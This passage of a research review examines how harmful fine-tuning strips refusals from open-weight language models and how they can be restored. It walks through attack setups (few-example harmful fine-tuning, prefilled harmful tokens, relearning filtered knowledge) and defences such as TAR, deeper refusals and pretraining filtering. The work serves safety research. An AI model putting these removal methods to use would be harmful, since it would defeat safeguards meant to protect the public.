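A better explanation is that alignment leaves traces that remain after it is removed. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained base models on safe answers, then on unsafe answers until their safety rate returned to its starting level, and then on safe answers again. The longer the first round of safe training, the faster the models became safe in the final round.

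They also checked whether the models had returned to their starting point. In one run, the original Gemma 2 2B gave the safe answers an average log-probability per token of −1.376. After safe training and its reversal, the average was −1.152 if the safe training had lasted 128 steps and −1.041 if it had lasted 1,024. The typical probability per token was therefore 25% originally and 35% after the longest training. Some of the rise could come from the unsafe training, which used requests from the same dataset, but that would not easily explain why the rise was larger after longer safe training. By the compression measure used for elasticity, the models had not fully returned to their starting point.

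The traces work in both directions. Models that had been misaligned and then corrected with good data became misaligned again within a few steps. A repaired model may therefore be easier to damage a second time, although Zhang, Li and colleagues found that damage became less effective over five rounds of damage and repair.

### Forces in both directions

Huang and colleagues also offer a theory of how fast refusals come and go. They split the effect of each training step into a driving force, which comes from the training data, and a rebound force, which comes from the model's current answers. The simplest version looks only at the first word of an answer. Let p be the probability that the model refuses. Let A be the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible opening words among refusals, and B the same sum among compliant answers. A is 1 if every refusal opens with the same word and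 smaller if the openings vary. The rebound force is

$$-pA+(1-p)B.$$

The first term pulls a refusing model away from refusing, and the second pulls a complying model away from complying. If the training examples resemble the answers the model would give anyway, safety examples add a driving force of A and harmful examples one of −B. The totals are

$$(1-p)(A+B)\quad\text{for safety examples},\qquad -p(A+B)\quad\text{for harmful examples},$$

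apart from a factor of p(1 − p) that both share. These are mirror images. A safety example pushes a model that refuses 5% of the time exactly as hard as a harmful example pushes one that refuses 95% of the time.

Unrelated data is different. If its answers open with neither kind of word, the driving force disappears and only the rebound is left. Suppose refusals always open with the same word (A = 1) and compliant answers with any of ten equally likely words (B = 0.1). The two terms balance when

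$$p=\frac{B}{A+B}=\frac{0.1}{1.1}\approx 9\%,$$

so training on unrelated data would gradually turn a model that usually refuses into one that usually complies. This would be a real asymmetry, but it comes from the sameness of refusals and would shrink if they were more varied. In line with this, Huang and colleagues found that models trained on a single fixed refusal lost their safety faster than models trained on varied ones, including when the later data was harmless.

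The simple version assumes that training on one request affects the answers to all others equally, which is not true of real models. The full theory allows for differences between requests but covers only supervised fine-tuning on limited data.

### A fourth-power law

Springer and colleagues, who predict that harmless training gradually bends toward the few directions in the weights on which safety depends, argue that fragile alignment is an intrinsic property of fine-tuning. The distance moved along those directions grows at least with the square of the training time t. The damage grows with the square of that distance, so

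$$\text{loss of alignment}\ \gtrsim\ \lambda\gamma^2t^4,$$

where λ measures how sharply safety depends on those directions and γ how strongly the path bends toward them. Doubling the training time would multiply this minimum damage by sixteen, which could make a gradual process look like a sudden collapse.

The result holds only early in training, and the theorem assumes that the path bends toward the safety directions. The main proof also assumes that the aligned model matches the developer's ideal behaviour perfectly, although the researchers say a weaker condition would be enough. Their experiments did not test whether the damage grows with the fourth power of time.

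Even if the law is correct, it supports an asymmetry between direct training and side effects, and does not make repair harder than removal. Training on safety examples moves the model directly along the safety directions, so repair can begin before the training path bends. Harmful examples are also direct training, so by the same theory their damage starts at once. If behaviour depends sharply on the safety directions, a short move back along them should also restore a lot.

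### How many steps a repair needs

Zhang and colleagues support their one-example repair with a theorem about the number of gradient steps. If L is the loss on the safety example, L* the lowest loss it can reach and η the learning rate, each step satisfies

$$L_{t+1}-L^*\le(1-\mu\eta)\,(L_t-L^*).$$

Every step removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining loss. Getting within ε of the lowest loss therefore takes a number of steps of order

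$$\frac{r\,\ell}{\mu}\,\log\frac{L_0-L^*}{\varepsilon}.$$

Here r is roughly the number of directions in which the loss curves appreciably, ℓ is a limit on how sharply it curves, and μ sets how steep the slope must be for a given amount of remaining loss. The proof assumes that r is small and that the slope never flattens out while the loss is still high. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, which fits the finding that larger models were as quick to repair as small ones.

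The starting point matters little because the bound on the number of steps depends on the logarithm of the initial loss. Suppose a damaged model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 5%, so that the loss on that word is 3.0. The bound for reducing the loss to 0.01 is then proportional to log(3.0/0.01), or 5.7. If worse damage had cut the probability a hundredfold, to 0.05%, the loss would be 7.6 and the logarithm 6.6, so the bound would rise by only 16%.

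This could explain why Zhang and colleagues needed no more than ten epochs to repair Llama 2-Chat, whether they had damaged it with 10, 100 or 1,000 harmful examples. But the damage also levels off early, so the starting loss may have differed little between 100 and 1,000 examples. The explanation also requires r, ℓ and μ to stay about the same as the damage grows. They may not always do so, because Lee and colleagues found that longer harmful training spread its changes over more directions.

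The proof does not depend on the example being a refusal. If L is the loss of an aligned model on a harmful example, the same theorem limits the number of steps needed to remove refusals. By the arithmetic above, making compliant openings a hundred times less likely would raise that limit by only 16%. The bound therefore explains why both removal and restoration can be fast, and it favors neither unless r, ℓ or μ differs between them.

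The theorem also covers only the loss on the training example. A model could memorise that one refusal and answer every other harmful request, and the theorem would still hold. It applies equally to the malware example, which only partly repaired the model, and the security question, which fully repaired it. Experiments are needed to determine how far refusal spreads to new requests.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, apply similar bounds to removal. The number of training steps in their bounds depends on curvature and on the distance between the starting weights and the target weights. That distance is the same in both directions, and it is usually short for fine-tuning because a pretrained model is already close to weights that do well on the new task. The researchers therefore tried to slow removal by increasing the curvature.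 They rescaled some weights and added layers that cancel the effect on the model's answers, which slowed training without changing the model's behaviour. But they also proved that an attacker who has full control of the weights and knows enough about such changes can undo them, with effort that grows only in proportion to the size of the model.

### One request against all requests

A separate argument is that the defender has more to achieve. An attacker needs the model to comply only with the requests they care about, while a defender needs it to refuse every harmful request and still answer all the others helpfully.

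Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove a version of this asymmetry for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs such as images into categories. Their attacker asks whether there is a slightly altered input that the classifier gets wrong. Their defender asks whether there are weights for which no such input exists. The attacker's question is NP-complete, which means an answer may be very hard to find but is easy to check. Even when the defender has only one input to protect, the defender's question belongs to a class called Σ₂ᴾ, which most computer scientists believe is strictly harder.

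The proof concerns worst-case computing time for classifiers built to encode logic puzzles, and does not cover training examples. The result also depends on which side acts last. Marro and Lombardi show that attacking becomes the harder problem when the defender instead checks each input as it arrives. Fine-tuning has a similar structure. A developer who wants durable refusals must find weights that preserve them after training on any small harmful dataset someone might choose later, while a developer repairing a model already knows the damage and only has to find one set of safety examples that reverses it.

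The two sides' goals also differ less than the argument implies. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) points out that an attacker wants a model that complies and remains capable, since harmful answers from an incoherent model are of little use. Many of the removal experiments, including the ten-example attack, also aimed for compliance with a wide range of harmful requests.

Part of the apparent asymmetry may come from how researchers judge results. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) notes that an attack counts as a success if it breaks one version of one model under favourable conditions, while a defence is expected to work across many models and against attackers who adapt. The repair studies had to meet an easier standard than most defences, because they only needed to find some safety examples that worked on a fixed list of requests. This is partly why their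 small counts are comparable with the attack counts. Restoring refusals that hold up against every later attack could take many more examples.

Whether the argument implies anything about the number of examples depends on generalisation. If a model learned its answer to each request separately, the defender would need an example for every harmful request, and an attacker with one request in mind would need one. But suppose each safety example restores refusals on a fraction g of the requests that still get through. After n examples, the share still getting through is

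$$(1-g)^n.$$

To get this to 1% or less, a defender needs 459 examples if g is 1%, but only two if g is 90%. Even the weakest one-example repair removed over 80% of the harmful answers, so having to cover every request adds very little to the number of examples needed.

The requirement to stay helpful matters more, because refusing selectively requires distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. A developer teaching refusals for the first time may need many examples to establish that distinction, while an attacker can train the model to disregard it. This is a good reason to expect first safety training to take more data than removing refusals, but a weaker reason to expect restoring them to take more, since harmful fine-tuning seems to leave most of a model's knowledge of what is harmful in place.

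## Experiments that change the original safety training

If refusals are easy to remove because of how developers teach them, a different kind of safety training should raise the number of harmful examples needed to remove them. The new training also needs to leave the model about as capable as before, since a model that can do very little is hard to misuse anyway. Researchers have changed the content and selection of the safety examples, the training objective and the pretraining data. Some of these changes protect refusals well against harmless fine-tuning, but the results against harmful fine-tuning are much weaker.

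### Refusals that start partway through an answer

Ordinary safety training mostly changes the first few words of a reply, so Qi, Panda and colleagues tried to teach Llama 2-Chat to refuse later as well. They collected 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model saw only the request and learned to refuse it. The other half, it saw the request followed by the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, and learned to break off and refuse. If x is the request, h the harmful answer, k the number of its tokens shown and r the refusal, the training minimised

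$$0.2\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+0.8\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big].$$

The second term covers harmless Alpaca requests x′ paired with the original model's answers y′, which preserved its ordinary behaviour. The extra training took 160 gradient steps.

The new training had little effect on the model's general abilities. MMLU and maths scores changed by less than half a point, and its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. When the researchers supplied the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate was 57.0% for the original model and 4.5% for the new one. A model trained on examples with at most 5 harmful tokens resisted openings of that length, but its attack success rate was 41.8% after 40 tokens. Ordinary refusals are therefore shallow because of the examples used in training,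 and 256 better examples were enough to correct much of the problem.

Deeper refusals also lasted longer under fine-tuning, but the advantage was much smaller when the new data was harmful. The table gives attack success rates after fine-tuning. The last column shows the original model, without extra safety training, fine-tuned with a warm-up in which the learning rate rose gradually over the first ten steps.

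| Later fine-tuning data | Original model | Deeper refusals | Original model, warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% | 89.4% |
| 100 identity-changing examples | 79.5% | 53.9% | 44.8% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% | 3.8% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| School maths | 3.3% | 0.9% | 2.9% |

Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples for 25 epochs still made the model with deeper refusals comply with more than half of the requests. The researchers did not vary the number of harmful examples, so the experiment does not show how many more an attacker would need to overcome the deeper refusals. They also did not run the same fine-tuning on a comparison model trained on 256 plain refusals. Guo and colleagues found that adding about that many plain refusals usually made a model's safety less durable, so the added depth probably explains the gain, but the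 two studies used different models and settings.

When the fine-tuning data was harmless, the warm-up worked nearly as well as the deeper refusals, and it needed no safety examples. It also barely changed scores on the new tasks. It seems to work because harmless fine-tuning does most of its damage at the start. Ten steps of training on dialogue summaries raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 22.1%, and a full run of more than 600 steps raised it only to 25.5%. Qi, Panda and colleagues suggest that a chat model assigns very high probability to friendly openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help", while the task data starts directly with the answer. To correct this mismatch, training makes large early changes to the first words of every reply, which may also disrupt refusals.

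At least in this experiment, much of the damage from harmless data came from starting training abruptly, which wasn't necessary for the model to learn the task. The 100 harmful examples were equally effective with or without a warm-up.

### Limiting changes to the first words

Qi, Panda and colleagues also left the safety training alone and changed the later fine-tuning. Their method reduces the push on a token once fine-tuning has made it much more likely than it was in the aligned model. If ρ is the number of times as likely the token at position t has become, its push is multiplied by

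$$w_t=\frac{2}{1+\rho_t^{\,\beta_t}}.$$

At the start ρ is 1, so the weight is 1 and the training is ordinary fine-tuning. The constant β sets how fast the weight shrinks after that. The researchers used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all later ones. Once a token has become ten times as likely, its weight is 0.48 if it is the first token, 0.02 if it is one of the next four and 0.89 if it comes later. The model can still learn new content but can hardly change how its answers begin.

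With this limit, 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate of Llama 2-Chat to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. For Gemma 7B, the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. Both models learned dialogue summaries and database queries almost as well as before. Llama's accuracy on school maths was 37.4% instead of 41.7%, while Gemma's did not fall. Applying the strongest limit to every token lowered the attack success rate further, to 0.5%, but reduced Llama's maths accuracy to 2.1%.

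The method also needs the warm-up, because the limit has no effect until the model has started to change. Without the warm-up, the rate was 29.1% after the harmful examples and 69.6% after the identity-changing examples.

The same hundred examples, repeated the same number of times, removed either nearly all the refusals or almost none, depending on the training procedure. A report of how many harmful examples an attack used should therefore also describe the procedure. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can choose a procedure that protects the refusals, but anyone who downloads the weights can avoid that protection by training with the ordinary loss.

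### Safety data unlike the later training data

Harmless examples can do more damage when they resemble one another. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) describes training Llama 2-Chat on 100 harmless requests for lists, all from a single cluster of similar Alpaca requests. The share of harmful answers rose from zero to 56.3%, compared with 75.0% after training on 100 harmful examples. The researchers suspected that safety training fails sooner when its examples resemble the later fine-tuning data.

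To test this, they did their own safety training on the base versions of Llama 2. They mixed about 52,000 ordinary conversations with safety examples, which paired harmful requests from BeaverTails with Llama 2-Chat's replies. From 7,774 such examples, they picked the 5,000 most similar to the later fine-tuning data, the 5,000 least similar, or 5,000 at random. They measured similarity by the cosine between a model's internal states for the two texts. The table shows the share of answers that a classifier labeled harmful for each selection.

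| Later fine-tuning data | 7B: similar, random, dissimilar | 13B: similar, random, dissimilar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0%, 6.7%, 6.7% | 16.7%, 11.3%, 10.3% |
| 100 harmless lists | 74.3%, 72.7%, 71.7% | 70.3%, 69.7%, 67.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 67.0%, 66.7%, 69.7% | 80.7%, 78.3%, 76.3% |
| Alpaca | 44.7%, 41.3%, 39.7% | 52.8%, 53.3%, 48.7% |
| Dialogue summaries | 39.0%, 36.7%, 35.7% | 80.3%, 76.3%, 70.0% |

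After fine-tuning, models trained on dissimilar safety data were safer than those trained on similar data in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by three to five points. The exception was the 7B model fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, which was slightly less safe with dissimilar data. The largest gap, ten points, was for the 13B model fine-tuned on dialogue summaries. But the 13B models trained on similar safety data were already about six points less safe on average beforehand, so much of that gap may not reflect how well the safety training survived fine-tuning.

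Choosing the safety data by similarity mattered less than using all of it. After fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, the 13B model originally trained on the full safety set gave harmful answers to 53.3% of requests, compared with 70.0% for the model trained on the best subset. Adding new safety examples to the later data mattered more. When they made up 3% of the dialogue data, the 7B model's rate of harmful answers fell from 39.0% to 4.3% if its original safety data was similar, and from 35.7% to 2.0% if it was dissimilar.

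*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* recommends that fine-tuning services keep several aligned models and give each customer the one whose safety data least resembles the customer's own. It also recommends keeping safety datasets private so that attackers cannot pick data to match them. Neither step would do much against openly harmful data, since every model in the study gave harmful answers to at least 64% of requests after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples.

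### Training against simulated attacks

A more direct approach is to include the attack in the safety training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR that does this. It starts from a model that already has some safeguard. In each round, the software simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, measures how safe the attacked version is, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attacked version should be safer. The training minimises

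$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

The first term is low when the model is still safe after the attack, and the second is low when the model keeps its ordinary abilities. The two λs set the balance between them. Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the result of a 64-step attack may not be feasible, so the researchers treat the attack as a fixed shift of the weights. They then apply the correction computed after the attack to the weights from before it.

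The results depended heavily on the goal chosen for the first term. When the researchers tried to make the attacker's loss as high as possible, the model learned to make it spike in the first few steps, and the attacker then recovered quickly. For dangerous knowledge, training the attacked model to be uncertain about the next token worked better and eventually blocked the simulated attacker at every step.

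The TAR experiments used Llama 3 8B Instruct and tested two safeguards: refusing harmful requests and blocking specialist knowledge related to weapons. Knowledge was measured with multiple-choice questions, on which guessing scores 25%. The attacks usually lasted 500 training steps. Ability means the MT-bench score in the refusal tests and MMLU accuracy on unrelated subjects in the knowledge tests.

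| Safeguard | After attack, without TAR | After attack, with TAR | Ability without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals (attack success rate) | 72.5% | 63.9% | 8.1, 6.3 |
| Biosecurity knowledge (accuracy) | 70.5% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemical security knowledge (accuracy) | 47.8% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity knowledge (accuracy) | 46.4% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

For refusals, the gain averaged under nine points over five attacks, and the model became noticeably worse at conversation. (The paper's text gives the rate with TAR as 61.7%.) The results for knowledge were much stronger. Accuracy after an attack was not far above guessing in two of the three subjects, though general accuracy fell by about 11 points. Tamirisa and colleagues also found that TAR was less reliable against attacks that used LoRA or similar methods, and against some learning rates that were not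 used in its training.

### Later tests of tamper resistance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left TAR out of its comparisons, partly because two earlier evaluations had found that TAR struggled against fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of the wider field, which found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands of steps of harmful training, but independent testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most.

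One reason for the gap is that a defence may resist the attack settings its designers tried but fail under others. Hossain and colleagues therefore tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They kept the most harmful result among those where the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 with StrongReject, which gives higher scores to compliant answers that are also specific and convincing.

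All 21 open models tested, including five with published defences, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The TAR version of Llama 3 8B Instruct did best among the defended models. Its highest score under any attack was 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. But its accuracy on MMLU-Pro before any attack was only about 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from ignoring the requested answer format, and the rest from wrong answers.

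Hossain and colleagues then trained seven defences themselves on three models of about 8 billion parameters. With four of the defences, average harmfulness after attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. Two others lowered the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy to between 7% and 9%, no better than guessing, and the models still scored at least 0.70 for harmfulness after attacks. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

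Some defences worked against a weaker attack, limited to 64 steps and to data in which 2% of the examples were harmful. After the researchers tuned the settings of a defence called Booster against this attack, Qwen3 8B's harmfulness score fell from 0.56 to 0.07, but Llama 3 8B's score fell only from 0.56 to 0.41. Under a full-strength attack, every version of the two defences they tuned scored at least 0.82. Such a defence could help when a few harmful examples get into a customer's data by accident, but an attacker who controls the data can use more harmful examples.

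Larger models were not more resistant either. After training on 64 harmful examples, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 0.86 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 0.93, both higher than the 8-billion-parameter versions of the same models. No defence in *TamperBench* preserved both refusals and ability against someone with the weights and a few dozen harmful examples.

### Safety data in pretraining

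All the methods so far work on a model that has finished pretraining. Developers could also introduce safety earlier, while the model is still learning its other abilities. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compares models that first received safety interventions at different points in pretraining, then fine-tunes them on harmless maths data.

The best time to start the interventions depended on the method used to generate text. With ordinary sampling from the most likely tokens, models stayed safest when the interventions began after 20% or 60% of pretraining. With another decoding method, SafeBeam, starting at the beginning of pretraining worked best. The researchers suggest that a model may benefit from training on general, safe text first. Interventions in the middle of pretraining also made models more resistant to hostile text added to a request.

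The order of training therefore affects how well safety survives harmless fine-tuning, much as the order of aligned and misaligned pretraining text affected later fine-tuning in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*. But harmless maths data is a mild test, because it did little damage even to ordinary Llama 2-Chat in several experiments. To find out whether early safety data changes how many examples it takes to remove refusals, researchers would have to fine-tune models on 10, 100 and 1,000 harmful examples, comparing those that received safety data early with those that received the same data at the end.

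### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Removing text from pretraining has had a far larger effect than any change to refusals. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a classifier to restore some of these documents in the last phase of training. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

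Filtering lowered the models' scores on the target subject but barely changed their scores on general tests. On a test of biology knowledge that serves as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, the unfiltered model scored 43.6% and the model with the milder filter scored 33.9%. Guessing would score 25%. MMLU accuracy was 45.7% for the unfiltered model and 44.7% for the one with the milder filter, which scored the same or slightly higher on three other general tests.

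The researchers then tried to teach the missing subject back by fine-tuning the models on 24,453 specialist documents. They went through the documents twice, for a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps, and the filtered models still substantially resisted relearning the subject. For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to unfiltered models, which trains them so that harmful text scrambles their internal states. Before any fine-tuning, this worked about as well as filtering. It quickly failed once the models were fine-tuned, even on ordinary Wikipedia text, which did not change the filtered models' knowledge of the subject.

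A rough calculation shows how much this differs from removing refusals. If each harmful example in the ten-example attack on Llama 2-Chat had 300 tokens, one epoch processed 3,000 tokens and all five epochs processed 15,000. The attempt to restore the filtered knowledge used

$$\frac{305{,}000{,}000}{15{,}000}\approx 20{,}000$$

times as many, and it fell short of its goal. The two attacks have different goals, so the ratio does not measure how much stronger one safeguard is than the other. It does show that fine-tuning cannot undo every kind of safety with a handful of examples.

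Whether the remover needs more data than the developer depends on whether the pretraining data counts as part of the protection. The 305 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of the pretraining data. But the developer has to pretrain the model anyway, and the filter adds no safety examples. Filtering increases the developer's computing by less than 1%, while the remover has to collect a large set of specialist documents.

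That collection may be the main obstacle. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and a few thousand more steps would have cost little. The researchers note that the wider project that produced the documents, along with tests, reportedly cost more than $200,000. They also caution that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, although no earlier test they surveyed had gone beyond 3,000.

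### Missing knowledge and learned refusals

The models in *Deep Ignorance* had no chat training and had never learned to refuse, so their resistance is not evidence that refusals can last. A model that refuses usually still has the knowledge it is withholding, so harmful examples only have to teach it to comply, and compliance generalizes easily from a few examples to many subjects. But learning one specialist fact does little to help a model learn others, so an attacker who wants to restore knowledge of a subject needs text that covers most of it.

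If this explanation is right, filtering should do little against behaviour that requires no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested two chat models from another group, one of which had trained on text with toxic and harmful material filtered out. They fine-tuned both on 3,900 harmful examples for 1,218 steps. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one and was considerably easier to mislead with a prompt full of examples. The researchers conclude that filtering may work for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as complying with harmful requests. Both models had only 1.7 billion parameters, so this evidence is limited. However, TAR also protected knowledge much better than refusals.

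The argument that the asymmetry is an artifact of present methods is therefore strongest for accidental damage. Starting fine-tuning gradually, making refusals deeper, or limiting changes to a response's first words each prevented most of the harm from fine-tuning on dialogue summaries and database queries, with few drawbacks. A company can get a similar result against deliberate removal only while it controls the fine-tuning. No method tested so far has made an open model's refusals withstand an attacker who has the weights without also making the model much less useful. Durable refusals may still be possible, since most attempts started from a finished model, and the few studies that changed pretraining did not measure how many harmful examples it took to undo the refusals.

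Filtering knowledge out of the training data has its own weakness, because a model can still use information supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models answered questions on the filtered subject well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this until the researchers also fine-tuned the models, and no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.
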